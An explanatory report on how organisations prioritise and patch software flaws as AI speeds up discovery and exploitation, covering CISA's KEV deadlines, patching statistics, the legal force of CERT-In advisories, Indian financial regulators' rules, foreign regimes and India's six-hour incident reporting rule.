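The CVE Project, which assigns identifiers to publicly disclosed flaws, published 57,883 records in the first eight months of 2026, according to the tracking site Zero Day Clock. Catalogues of exploited flaws gained 674 entries in the same period. The site warns against dividing one number by the other, partly because the CVE count has grown as more organisations gained the right to issue identifiers. Still, a firm that treats every record as urgent will spend most of its time on flaws that nobody is attacking.

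Organisations have traditionally chosen which flaws to patch first by severity. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10 according to how an attacker reaches it, what access the attack requires and how much damage it can do. Scores of 9 and above are critical, and scores from 7 to 8.9 are high. CERT-In uses both terms without defining them, presumably in this sense. The basic score describes only the flaw, so it is the same for a bank's login server and a disconnected laptop.

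AI may also be inflating severity ratings. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) cites a comparison by Patrick Garrity of the research firm VulnCheck, in which an AI model rated 74% of flaws as high severity, while the software's maintainers rated 40% that way. Garrity also found that attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that Berkeley researchers had identified.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of response teams, publishes new estimates daily. Suppose one flaw has a severity of 9.8 and an EPSS probability of 1%, while another has a severity of 7.5 and a probability of 60%. A firm that sorts by severity will fix the first one sooner, although the second is probably more dangerous. Because EPSS uses a statistical model trained on past attacks, its estimates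 may be slow to rise if AI makes it worthwhile to exploit flaws that attackers used to find too laborious.

CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) lists flaws that attackers have already used, rather than predicting which ones they will use. In early December 2026 it held 1,814 flaws with a due date for repair, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*. CISA adds a flaw only after someone has noticed an attack, which is too late for the earliest victims. CERT-In recommends using the catalogue together with EPSS and an assessment of how much the business depends on the affected system.

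### CISA's deadlines

Under CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 directive that set up the list, federal civilian agencies had two weeks to fix newer flaws on it and six months to fix older ones. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) replaced that directive with another, BOD 26-04, partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and an attack. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, lists the four questions that now determine an agency's deadline:

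- Can outsiders reach the system?
- Is the flaw on the KEV list?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does a successful attack give total control of the system, or only partial control?

Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, explains in *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) that CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for every flaw, so an agency has to work out only whether its own system is exposed. Depending on which of the sixteen possible combinations of answers applies, the agency has 3, 14 or 60 days to patch the flaw, or can wait until the system's next major upgrade.

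CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that agencies have three days to patch a flaw that meets all four criteria, and must also check whether an intruder has already got in. Tenable reads the directive as applying this strictest treatment to any listed flaw that gives an attacker total control, even on an internal system. Checking for intruders matters because a patch doesn't remove anyone who has already exploited the flaw. CISA's guidance tells agencies to save the contents of a machine's memory before patching it, since a restart would destroy that evidence, and to finish a report within 72 hours of the flaw's listing.

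CISA's shortest limit is therefore six times as long as CERT-In's 12 hours. The gap is wider for less dangerous flaws. CISA lets an agency postpone fixing a flaw that meets none of the four criteria, perhaps for a year or more. CERT-In's timetable has no such option, and CERT-In expects firms to deal with high-severity flaws within five days.

CISA's approach frees time for the flaws that matter most. At one large agency that CISA examined, 1% of the flaws fell under the three-day limit and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, still expected three-day deadlines to be frequent, and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could keep to them. Of the nine flaws that CISA added to the KEV catalogue between 27 November and 4 December 2026, seven had a three-day limit and two had 14 days, which supports his view that short deadlines would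 be frequent. That high share is compatible with the 1% figure because most of an agency's flaws never appear in the catalogue.

Some of these short deadlines cover very common software. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported on 27 October that agencies had two days left to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites. The full timetable takes effect on 7 December 2026, so there is no record yet of how well agencies keep to it. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's programme for approving cloud services, told providers in June that the monthly scans most of them relied on were no longer sufficient. A firm that scans once a month may not find a flaw until after a three-day deadline has passed.

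### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A firm has 300 servers and 200 staff hours a month for patching, or ten hours on each of 20 working days. Every month 40 new flaws affect it, arriving evenly through the month. Staff need an average of four hours per flaw to find the affected servers, test the patch, install it and scan again. They always fix the most urgent flaws first.

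| Type of flaw and CERT-In's limit | Flaws per month | Hours needed | Flaws after disclosures triple | Hours needed | Fixed on time after tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exploited, exposed system (12 hours) | 2 | 8 | 6 | 24 | 6 |
| Critical, exposed system (1 day) | 4 | 16 | 12 | 48 | 12 |
| Known exploited, internal system (1 day) | 2 | 8 | 6 | 24 | 6 |
| Critical, high-value internal system (3 days) | 4 | 16 | 12 | 48 | 12 |
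| High severity (5 days) | 28 | 112 | 84 | 336 | 14 |
| **Total** | **40** | **160** | **120** | **480** | **50** |

Before the increase, the firm needs 160 of its 200 hours and meets every time limit. Afterwards it needs 480 hours. The four more urgent groups take 144, and the remaining 56 cover only 14 of the 84 high-severity flaws, so the backlog grows by 70 flaws every month. If attackers start using one of these flaws, it becomes an emergency with a time limit of a day or less.

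The example understates the firm's difficulty in two ways. If CISA lists a flaw on a Friday evening, the firm misses the 12-hour limit unless somebody works that night. Flaws also tend to arrive in batches, because Microsoft and several other large vendors publish most of their patches on the second Tuesday of the month. If 20 of the original 40 flaws arrived on one Tuesday, patching them would take 80 hours. Staff would finish the last one on the eighth working day and miss the five-day limit, even though the firm has more than enough staff hours over the whole month.

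To keep up with 120 flaws, the firm would have to more than double its patching hours or cut the work on each flaw from four hours to an hour and forty minutes. It could also postpone more of them. If 60% could wait, as at the agency CISA examined, the remaining 48 would take 192 hours, just within the firm's current capacity. That percentage is optimistic, because this firm's list contains only serious flaws, fewer of which can safely wait.

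### How long organisations take to patch

Most organisations are far from meeting these limits, according to Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports Verizon's figures for more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025 they fully fixed 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation had 16 listed flaws to patch, up from 11.

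The security company Qualys contributed more than a billion anonymised records to that research, covering four of Verizon's annual reports. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) explains that Qualys tracked the share of affected machines that still had a flaw each week after CISA listed it. This shows how quickly repairs happen, which a year-end count cannot. In 2025, 35% of cases were still open after 28 days, compared with 27% in 2024. For 9%, Qualys saw no near-term prospect of a fix.

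Qualys found that the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it held steady at nine days, and that organisations closed more cases than in any earlier year. But the number of cases had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Some of that growth may reflect Qualys scanning more machines, and Qualys sells the automated patching it recommends. Its figure of nine days is probably lower than Verizon's 43 because Verizon counts a flaw as fully fixed only when the last affected machine has the patch.

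The organisations that did best started patching before CISA listed a flaw, using threat intelligence to guess which flaws attackers would exploit. In 2025 they fixed 63.7 million cases before listing, 30% more than the year before. The total number of cases rose faster, so the share fixed before listing fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

All of this predates Mythos. AI has since added to the work of writing patches, which must happen before organisations can install them. By 22 May 2026 Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws found by Mythos to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75 of them, according to the policy organisation Aspen Digital. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports down because they lacked the capacity to design fixes. The number patched was low partly because many of the reports were recent. But the Center for Internet Security's *Security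 Stagflation* says excess demand has also caused established programmes for reporting flaws to close, including the one run by cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool.

### How soon attackers exploit a flaw

Most recent studies find that attackers start exploiting flaws within days of disclosure. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began to exploit in the third quarter of 2026. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that exploitation began an average of three days after disclosure. Attackers could exploit 34 of the 43 flaws without a login or any action by a user.

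CrowdSec, whose free security software reports attacks from 500,000 servers, studied 332 exploited flaws between late 2024 and mid-2026. Attackers used 36% of them within a day of publication and another 27% within a week. All the flaws can be reached over the internet, so the sample is a good test of CERT-In's time limits for exposed systems. A firm that always patched within a day would still have been too late for some of the 36%.

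The most alarming figures come from narrower samples. CrowdStrike, another security company, found that attackers struck within 48 hours in 91% of cases and within 35 minutes in the fastest (Cerrudo, 2026, *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*). CrowdStrike counted only exploited flaws for which someone had already published working attack code, so attackers had little left to do.

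Google's threat researchers estimate that in 2025 exploitation began on average seven days before a patch was available, compared with 63 days after it in 2018. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* takes these figures from *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report by Google's incident-response firm, Mandiant. The report draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, but firms tend to call in such investigators for serious break-ins, so the average may not be typical. A few zero-days that attackers used for months can also pull an average below zero. Until a zero-day has a patch, firms need the temporary measures in the last row of CERT-In's timetable.

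*The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) reports an apparently opposite result from 1,656 flaws on CISA's list. The median gap between publication and confirmed exploitation was 272 days, and for 47% of the flaws the gap was more than a year. This method overstates the delay because CISA may add a flaw long after the first attack, and because it started the list in 2021 with nearly 300 flaws, many of them already years old.

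Even so, Heaton is right that old flaws remain dangerous. The 50 flaws that CrowdSec sees attackers use most include some from 2002, 2012 and 2013. Attackers exploit a small number of new flaws within hours and keep using old ones for as long as they find unpatched machines. A firm that puts all its staff on this week's disclosures leaves older flaws open, and the 70 flaws postponed each month in the example above could become similarly dangerous.

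AI does not yet explain most of the speed. Rapid7 found operational use of AI in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked, and people still chose the targets in the documented cases. The true share could be higher, because some attackers may use AI without leaving a trace.

### When haste does damage

Administrators have a good reason to delay patches, since a faulty update can stop a business as thoroughly as an attack. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. It was a routine update to security software, not a patch, but installing any new code everywhere at once carries the same danger. A hurried patch may also fail to fix the flaw. Log4j's maintainers released a second patch within days because the first was incomplete.

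A firm can lower this risk by testing a patch on a few machines for some hours before installing it on the rest. This is much easier in three days than in 12 hours. Some machines, such as those that run a production line or monitor patients, cannot restart on demand.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026) tells security chiefs to reconsider how much downtime they will accept for patching, now that attackers need less time. An online shop may well be better off losing an hour of night-time sales to a bad patch than leaving a critical flaw open for a week, but an hour of downtime in an intensive care ward could lead to deaths.

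CERT-In's wording already addresses much of the objection. For exposed systems, a firm may "patch, mitigate, or remove exposure", so it can meet the 12-hour limit by disconnecting a vulnerable server from the internet, which gives staff time to test the patch. CISA also gives agencies longer to patch systems they take off the internet. Tenable calculated that this step alone could allow 76.7% of flaws to wait until the next upgrade. Tenable has an interest in the result because it sells tools for finding exposed systems, but the step causes little disruption where a test server or an administrator's login page never needed to be public.

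A bank cannot disconnect its payment site every time someone finds a flaw. It has to rely on partial measures, such as a web application firewall, which filters out requests that look like attacks. These measures can also fail, as they did during the Log4j emergency, when attackers soon learned to disguise their requests and a widely recommended settings change turned out not to protect every system. CERT-In therefore asks firms to scan or test again after a fix, which is even more necessary after a stopgap.

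Patching statistics rarely show whether a firm has protected an unpatched machine in another way, such as by isolating it from other systems. A scanner may still record the flaw as open, so Verizon's and Qualys's figures probably overstate how many unpatched machines an attacker could reach.

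## When does an advisory become an obligation?

A firm that ignores CERT-In's advice to patch critical flaws within a day breaks no law, but the advice can become binding later. CERT-In can repeat it in a statutory direction, and disobeying a direction is a crime in India. The firm's regulator, if it has one, can write the advice into its rules. A customer can put it in a contract, or an auditor can measure the firm against it. After a breach, a court or regulator may also treat the advice as evidence of what a careful firm would have done. Since April 2026, India's financial regulators have done more than CERT-In to make frontier AI advice binding.

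### Section 70B

Section 70B of the Information Technology Act 2000 deals with advice and orders in separate subsections. Subsection (4)(e) covers guidelines, advisories, vulnerability notes and white papers. Subsection (6) lets the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) demand information from, and give directions to, service providers, intermediaries (businesses such as social networks and hosting firms that carry or store other people's data), data centres, companies and "any other person". *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team issues blueprint for reducing exposure* (2026), a commentary by the law firm JSA, cites both subsections as the authority for CERT-In's publications.

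Subsection (7) penalises only those who disobey a direction or withhold information that CERT-In has demanded. Ignoring an advisory therefore carries no penalty, even if CERT-In rates the advisory high severity. CERT-In issued its April 2022 directions, which include the six-hour reporting rule, under subsection (6). Mondaq's *Issuance of directions by Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In)* describes them as obligatory because they were issued under that subsection.

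The maximum penalty for disobeying CERT-In's orders used to be a year in prison, a fine of 100,000 rupees, or both. The Jan Vishwas Act of 2023 raised the maximum fine to 10 million rupees (roughly US$100,000) from 30 November 2023, according to MeitY's *Gazette Notifications regarding date of appointment* (2023). The Act kept the prison term, although its main purpose was to replace criminal punishment for business offences with civil penalties. For example, intermediaries that deliberately failed to preserve records used to face up to three years in prison, and now face only a civil penalty of up to 2.5 million rupees. Parliament evidently wanted CERT-In's orders to remain enforceable by prosecution.

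The one-crore maximum still appears to apply. A second Jan Vishwas Act, passed in 2026, amended 79 central Acts, but TaxGuru's *Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act, 2026* does not list the Information Technology Act among them. The 2023 Act raises the fines it covers every three years (Dhariwal, 2026, *The Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Bill, 2026*), each time by 10% of the minimum fine, according to TaxGuru. Section 70B sets no minimum fine, so the increase due around the end of November 2026 will not change the one-crore maximum.

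Under subsection (8), reproduced by the legal website Lawgist, a court may take up the offence only if an officer authorised by CERT-In files a complaint. A customer whose data leaked because a company defied a direction therefore cannot prosecute under this section, though other laws may allow a claim for compensation.

### Is the Blueprint a mandate?

CERT-In's Blueprint of May 2026 is worded as advice, although some news reports called it a patching mandate. CERT-In writes that organisations are "encouraged" to implement the recommendations according to their own risks, and it labels the patching timetable "indicative". Elsewhere it says that measures "should be implemented", which sounds firmer but creates no penalty.

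The Blueprint's limits of 12 hours and one day are easy to mistake for obligations because they resemble the deadlines that CISA imposes on American agencies. The Blueprint also restates the six-hour reporting rule, which is compulsory only because of the 2022 directions.

JSA describes the Blueprint as non-binding guidance, but also as a detailed benchmark and a sign of what regulators will expect later. The law firm Khaitan & Co goes further in *Frontier AI Risk Defence*, its commentary on the April advisory. Khaitan accepts that the advisory lacks the legal force of the 2022 directions, but argues that regulators increasingly treat high-severity advisories as compliance benchmarks, and that CERT-In has previously required firms to show that they were following the relevant ones.

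Khaitan names no case, and no published Indian judgment or CERT-In order appears to penalise a firm for ignoring an advisory. Khaitan may still be right, because CERT-In handles most incidents in private and a law firm may know of demands that never became public. CERT-In's power to demand information also makes the claim plausible. After a break-in, it can ask a company what it did about a particular advisory, and refusing to answer is an offence. A company can admit that it did nothing without committing an offence, but a regulator or an injured customer might later find that written admission.

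Khaitan also points to draft amendments to India's rules for intermediaries, under which intermediaries would be expected to comply with advisories and clarifications. This is weaker support, because a draft is not binding and even the final rules would not cover a hospital or car manufacturer that is not an intermediary. An intermediary that neglects its duties under those rules loses its "safe harbour", the protection from liability for what its users post, according to NeGD's *The Information Technology Act 2000*. That sanction would be poorly suited to a security failure such as leaving a server unpatched. The government would also have little reason to propose the change if advisories already bound intermediaries.

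JSA's reading is safer under current law. Khaitan's more closely fits banks and stockbrokers, whose regulators can use their own powers to make them act on CERT-In's advice.

### Advice as evidence of reasonable care

Verma argues that the April advisory does not directly create liability but may influence what later counts as "reasonable security practice". Indian law allows for this. Under section 43A of the Information Technology Act, a company that negligently fails to protect sensitive personal data must compensate the people it harms. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 replaces that provision with a duty to take "reasonable security safeguards", although its core duties were not yet in force when Khaitan wrote.

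The maximum penalty for breaching the new duty is 2.5 billion rupees, 250 times the maximum fine for disobeying CERT-In. Whoever decides a case under that duty will need some standard of what is reasonable, and a CERT-In warning about the flaw the intruders used would be hard to dismiss. Ignoring an advisory could therefore eventually cost a company far more under data protection law than disobeying a direction would under section 70B.

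Authorities abroad have already used advice in this way. In March 2017 US-CERT, then the American government's response team, warned of a flaw in Apache Struts, free software for building websites. The credit-reporting company Equifax told its staff to patch within 48 hours, but nobody checked that they had, and intruders took data on about 147 million people. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, cited the warning in its 2019 complaint. Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with the commission and other authorities.

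The UK's data protection regulator fined the airline Cathay Pacific £500,000 in 2020 over a breach that affected about 9.4 million customers. It pointed out that the airline had failed to meet four of the five basic requirements of Cyber Essentials, a scheme that is voluntary for most private companies. Equifax and Cathay Pacific were punished for neglecting a general legal duty to protect data, not for disobeying a response team, but the advice helped to show that they had neglected that duty.

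Indian decisions have so far relied more on duties specific to banks. In 2013 an adjudicating officer in Maharashtra ordered Punjab National Bank to pay 4.5 million rupees to a Pune company that had lost money to phishing. The company had answered the fraudulent email and had to bear part of the loss. But the officer also blamed the bank for poor checks on the accounts that received the money. The central bank's know-your-customer rules cover such checks.

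Ignoring some of CERT-In's advice would be stronger evidence of negligence than ignoring the rest. Multi-factor authentication is cheap and common, so a company that left it off its administrators' accounts would struggle to defend itself. Missing the 12-hour patching limit would be weaker evidence because hardly anyone meets it. The median time for a full fix is 43 days, so a company that took a week could show that it was much faster than its peers. Its defence would be stronger still if it had recorded at the time why it needed the week and how it protected the server meanwhile.

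### India's financial regulators

A financial regulator can inspect a firm, question its directors and order changes before any breach occurs. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) sent commercial banks an advisory on AI-accelerated threats on 27 April 2026, the day after CERT-In issued its own, and sent another to non-bank payment operators on 1 June. KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026) summarises them as six groups of measures for defending systems and thirteen for governing the firm's own use of AI.

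Much of this repeats CERT-In's advice, but some items produce records that an inspector can check. Banks should formally record, approve and track every exception to their patching rules. They should also treat an AI agent with access to their systems as a privileged user, limit its permissions, require approval for certain actions, log everything it does and review its access periodically.

The RBI then gave banks and other firms it regulates until the end of June to complete a "gap assessment" and a plan with dates, both approved by their boards, according to Outlook Business' *RBI moves to shield banks from emerging AI threats*, citing the newspaper *Business Standard*. A gap assessment compares what a firm does now with what it should do. If a board approves a plan to replace an unsupported server by October, an inspector who finds the server still running in November can ask the directors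 why, whether or not the original advisory was binding.

On 31 July the Reserve Bank of India (2026) issued binding cybersecurity Directions for commercial banks under the Banking Regulation Act, effective immediately. Banks "shall" continuously monitor CERT-In's advisories and apply security patches "expeditiously" under their own patch management policies. They must also have an emergency process for critical flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Foreign banks' Indian branches may depart from many other paragraphs of the Directions if the Reserve Bank accepts their explanation, but not from the paragraph that sets these requirements.

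King Stubb & Kasiva's *Cybersecurity, Technology Risk, Resilience and Assurance Framework, July 31, 2026* (2026) lists parallel Directions for other institutions, including small finance banks, urban co-operative banks and non-bank lenders. The law firm says they consolidate and update existing requirements, so the RBI did not write all of the requirements in response to frontier AI.

The Directions require banks to pay attention to CERT-In but not to adopt its timetable. Suppose a bank's policy allows three days to patch a critical flaw on an exposed server, while the Blueprint suggests one. If the bank finishes in two days, it has followed its policy, though an inspector may still ask whether three days is "expeditious". If a second bank has copied CERT-In's one-day limit into its policy and also takes two days, it has broken its own rule and probably the Directions as well. The second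 bank is easier to fault even though it is no less secure, so banks have a reason to set limits they are sure of meeting, unless the RBI judges the policies themselves as strictly as it judges compliance with them.

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates the stock market, issued its *Advisory on Emerging Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) on 5 May. Despite its title, the document is a circular under section 11(1) of the SEBI Act, the provision SEBI ordinarily cites for circulars that regulated firms must follow. The circular names Claude Mythos as an example of the new tools and covers exchanges, brokers, mutual funds, investment advisers and most other firms SEBI regulates.

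The demands in SEBI's advisory vary in force. Exchanges and depositories (which hold investors' shares electronically) "shall" direct their approved software vendors to assess the risks from AI tools that find flaws. Eligible firms "shall" speed up joining a shared monitoring centre that India's two main stock exchanges set up, but firms "may" include AI models' abilities among their risk scenarios. SEBI wants patches installed "on immediate basis" but doesn't specify a number of hours. An inspector can easily check whether a broker has joined the monitoring centre, but would find it much harder to prove that the broker patched too slowly.

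SEBI also created a task force, cyber-suraksha.ai, to share information about threats and agree on a common response. SEBI's web portal, *Cyber Suraksha*, passes CERT-In's advisories on to the market, including one from October about AI agents gaining unauthorised access and another from November about AI-driven attacks on financial firms. Mondaq's *Fortifying the Digital Frontier* reports that the clearing house NCCL sent SEBI's circular to its own members and asked them to take note of it. Forwarding a CERT-In advisory doesn't make it binding, but it makes it much harder for a broker to claim not to have known about it.

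### Financial regulators abroad

Some regulators explain how their existing rules apply to AI instead of writing new ones. New York's Department of Financial Services did this in October 2024. It told banks and insurers that its AI guidance added no requirements to its cybersecurity regulation, but it described the AI threats they should consider in the risk assessments the regulation already required. A firm that left AI out of its assessment could therefore be in breach of the existing regulation.

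Since 2020, Singapore's central bank has required financial firms to install security patches within a time that matches the risk of each flaw. If AI shortens the time attackers need to exploit a flaw, a delay that was acceptable in 2020 may no longer be acceptable under the same rule. In Canada, the banking regulator OSFI refers firms to frontier AI guidance that remains voluntary, but it already supervises how those firms manage technology risk.

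Rules this general still apply as the threat changes, and firms avoid a new set of forms each time a stronger model appears. But a firm may learn what "matches the risk" means only when an inspector disagrees with its interpretation. India's gap assessments reduce that uncertainty because banks must commit to dates in advance.

### Contracts and audits

Contracts extend these duties to companies that no financial regulator supervises. Many smaller Indian banks rent their "ATM switch", the system that connects cash machines to customers' accounts, from an outside provider. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) requires banks to write security controls into their contracts with these providers, such as changing default passwords and fixing vulnerabilities promptly. Banks must also send providers any regulators' circulars, advisories and alerts that concern ATM switches, "for necessary compliance".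 A provider that ignores them risks losing its customers or paying damages, and the bank remains accountable to the RBI for the risk.

Insurers can enforce advice in much the same way. In 2022, after a ransomware attack on the electronics company International Control Services, the American insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the company's cyber policy. Travelers alleged that the company had wrongly stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication on its systems. No law had required the company to use it, but within weeks the company agreed to the cancellation.

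An auditor's report can have a similar effect. In the Blueprint, CERT-In recommends continuous security audits in line with its audit policy guidelines. If an auditor checks patching against the Blueprint's timetable, each late patch becomes a finding that somebody has to answer. In a bank, security test findings go to senior management, and a board committee receives a report on unresolved ones at least every quarter. The Directions also tell banks to be "guided by" CERT-In's audit guidelines when they use CERT-In-approved auditors. A private company with no regulator may do nothing with the report unless a customer or lender asks to see it.

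### Binding rules in other countries

The US government has some of the most exact patching deadlines, but they apply to few organisations. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 lets CISA issue binding operational directives to federal civilian agencies, and one of these now sets three-day patching deadlines. CISA's directives do not cover the defence department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems or private companies. CISA only urges companies to use its catalogue of exploited flaws, although a contractor that runs a system for an agency may have to meet the same deadlines. The Act provides no fines for agencies, so CISA relies on progress reports and pressure from the White House budget office and Congress.

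Singapore's Cybersecurity Act of 2018 is aimed mainly at critical infrastructure. The Commissioner of Cybersecurity designates particular computer systems that essential services such as power, water, banking and health care depend on. The systems' owners must follow codes of practice, which set general standards. The Commissioner can also direct an owner in writing to take a specific step, and disobeying without a reasonable excuse is a crime. The frontier AI advisory that Singapore published in April 2026 is neither a code nor a direction, but the Commissioner could order a power company to do something the advisory only recommends, without requiring the same of every business in the country.

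The European Union's NIS2 Directive covers many more organisations, generally medium-sized and large ones in sectors such as energy, transport, health, digital services and parts of manufacturing. They must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures in ten areas, including incident handling, supply chains, vulnerability handling and, where appropriate, MFA. The directive sets no patching deadline. Whether a measure is appropriate depends partly on the state of the art and the likelihood of an attack, so a national agency's warning about a new AI model can raise the standard without any change in the law. Authorities can also give the more important organisations binding instructions with deadlines.

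NIS2 took effect unevenly because most member states missed the 17 October 2024 deadline for writing it into national law. The European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of them the following month.

| Instrument | Who must comply | What they must do | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-In direction under section 70B(6) | Companies, service providers and "any other person" | Follow the order | Up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 10 million rupees, or both |
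| RBI's July 2026 Directions | Commercial banks, with parallel rules for other lenders | Monitor CERT-In's advisories and patch under their own policies | Action by the RBI under banking law |
| US binding operational directive | Federal civilian agencies | Meet exact deadlines | No fine; oversight by the budget office and Congress |
| Singapore's written direction | Owners of designated critical systems | Take the step specified | Up to two years in prison, a fine of up to S$100,000, or both |
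| EU's NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | Take appropriate measures in ten areas | For the most important organisations, maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

As section 70B(6) is worded, CERT-In could order every company in India to patch within 12 hours. It is unusual for an agency to be able to impose such an exact requirement so broadly. The United States sets exact deadlines for a few hundred bodies at most, while the EU sets general duties for many thousands.

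CERT-In would have to rewrite the timetable before making it a binding direction. It hasn't specified when the 12 hours begin, which a criminal court would need to know, and because the limit applies only "where feasible", almost every defendant could argue that meeting it wasn't feasible. A direction to all companies would also expose the owner of a ten-person workshop to the same prison term as the head of a bank. CERT-In could avoid most of these problems by following Singapore's example and limiting a direction to critical infrastructure and to flaws that attackers are already using, with the time limit running from when a patch becomes available.

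## How does India's six-hour reporting rule work?

CERT-In requires every company in India to report listed cyber incidents within six hours, but it has never ordered them all to patch by a deadline. Under its *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (28 April 2022), the six hours start when an organisation notices the incident or hears of it from someone else. Organisations must also keep logs, synchronise their clocks and name a contact, and some technology companies must record who their customers are.

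Reporting was compulsory before 2022 but had no fixed deadline. The Government of India's *Information Technology (The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team …) Rules, 2013* (2014) required victims to report ten types of incident "as early as possible" and gave companies a "reasonable time" to do so. CERT-In wrote in the Directions that the information it needed for an investigation was sometimes missing or not readily available. It therefore set the six-hour limit and doubled the list to twenty types.

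### Who must report, and what

The Directions cover service providers, intermediaries, data centres, companies and government bodies. The Internet Society (2022) gives internet providers, cryptocurrency exchanges, search engines and online shops as examples. "Body corporate", the legal term for companies, includes sole proprietorships, so the six-hour deadline also applies to a self-employed tailor with a payment app. Private individuals may report incidents but are not required to.

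On 18 May 2022 CERT-In (2022) published answers to 44 frequently asked questions (FAQs) about the Directions. The answers confirm that foreign companies serving Indian users must comply, and that no contract can transfer the duty or keep an incident secret from CERT-In. If intruders steal a shop's customer records from its outsourcing company's server, each company that notices the theft must report it. The law firm Linklaters therefore expected CERT-In to receive several reports of the same incident. Duplicate reports take time to sort but can be useful, because the outsourcing company knows what happened on the server and the shop knows whose records were on it.

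The twenty types of incident range from ransomware and data breaches to fake mobile apps and hijacked social media accounts. The last type on the list covers attacks and suspicious activity affecting AI systems. CERT-In's FAQs describe this type as attacks on machine learning models, for example with deceptive data that makes a model malfunction.

In that explanation, AI is the target, not the attacker. If a criminal uses an AI agent to break into a payroll server, the company reports unauthorised access, as it would if a person had done it. CERT-In's *Incident Reporting Form* (2022) has no field for whether the attacker used AI, so CERT-In's incident totals cannot show how many attacks involved frontier models unless victims volunteer that detail.

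Companies don't have to report a vulnerability that isn't connected to an incident. For example, a company that uses an AI model to find fifty flaws in its own software can fix them without telling CERT-In.

### When the six hours start

The six hours start when the organisation notices the incident or is told about it, not when the intrusion happens. A company that discovers in June that someone broke in during March can still report on time. CERT-In expects organisations to have reasonable means of detecting incidents, but a company that monitors its systems poorly will notice fewer incidents and so have fewer to report.

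CERT-In doesn't define "noticing". Waiting for proof is risky, because the 2013 Rules define a cyber security incident as a "real or suspected" event.

The FAQs add a condition that is absent from the Directions. According to CERT-In, the six-hour limit applies to a listed incident that also meets one of these criteria:

- It is severe, such as an intrusion or ransomware, and affects public information infrastructure.
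- It is a data breach or data leak.
- It is among the "large-scale or most frequent incidents", such as intrusions into computers or websites.
- It affects human safety.

Three of the four criteria closely follow a list in the 2013 Rules that sets which victims CERT-In helps first, which is probably why they work badly as a legal test. "Most frequent" makes sense for an agency planning its workload, but a company cannot easily tell whether its incident is of a frequent kind.

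CERT-In also states that the FAQs are not a legal document. A court would start with the Directions, which have no severity test. A company that relied on the FAQs would still have a reasonable defence in practice, because CERT-In promises there to seek penalties only for deliberate non-compliance.

### What to send, and what happens next

A first report can be very short. CERT-In accepts reports by email, phone or fax, and using its form is optional. The form asks for:

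- the reporter's contact details and the type of incident
- whether the affected system is critical to the organisation's mission
- readily available technical details, such as the system's internet address, operating system and location
- a brief description of what happened

The Directions also require organisations to provide their logs with the report, which few could do properly in six hours. The FAQs let them send what they have and add the rest "within reasonable time". A company could first report only that ransomware has locked its order system and that it doesn't yet know how the attackers got in.

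If CERT-In confirms an incident, it assigns a tracking number and advises the victim's administrators on containment and recovery, according to the government-backed information portal Vikaspedia. It doesn't send anyone to the victim's premises. An officer of at least Deputy Secretary rank can demand more information by a set time, and CERT-In can ask to receive it in near real time.

Under the 2013 Rules, CERT-In may not identify a victim or reporter without written consent or a court order. But the Rules also let it disclose relevant information to "stakeholders" for several broad purposes, including better cyber security in India. This power weakens the promise of confidentiality, which may worry a company that fears bad publicity.

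### Three events at one firm

In a hypothetical example, a program scans an online pharmacy's public website for an old flaw, as it does with thousands of other sites. The only scanning on CERT-In's list of reportable incidents is "targeted" scanning of "critical" networks or systems. This scan isn't targeted and the public website isn't critical, so the pharmacy has nothing to report. It would have to report if someone spent three days probing the server that holds its prescriptions.

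It can be unclear when the six hours start. For example, someone abroad logs in to an accounts clerk's account with the correct password at 23:40 on Tuesday, and the monitoring software raises an alert. An analyst opens the alert at 08:00 on Wednesday, and at 09:15 the clerk says by phone that the login wasn't hers. This is unauthorised access, which is on CERT-In's list of reportable incidents, but the six hours could start when the software raises the alert, when the analyst opens it or when the clerk denies logging in.

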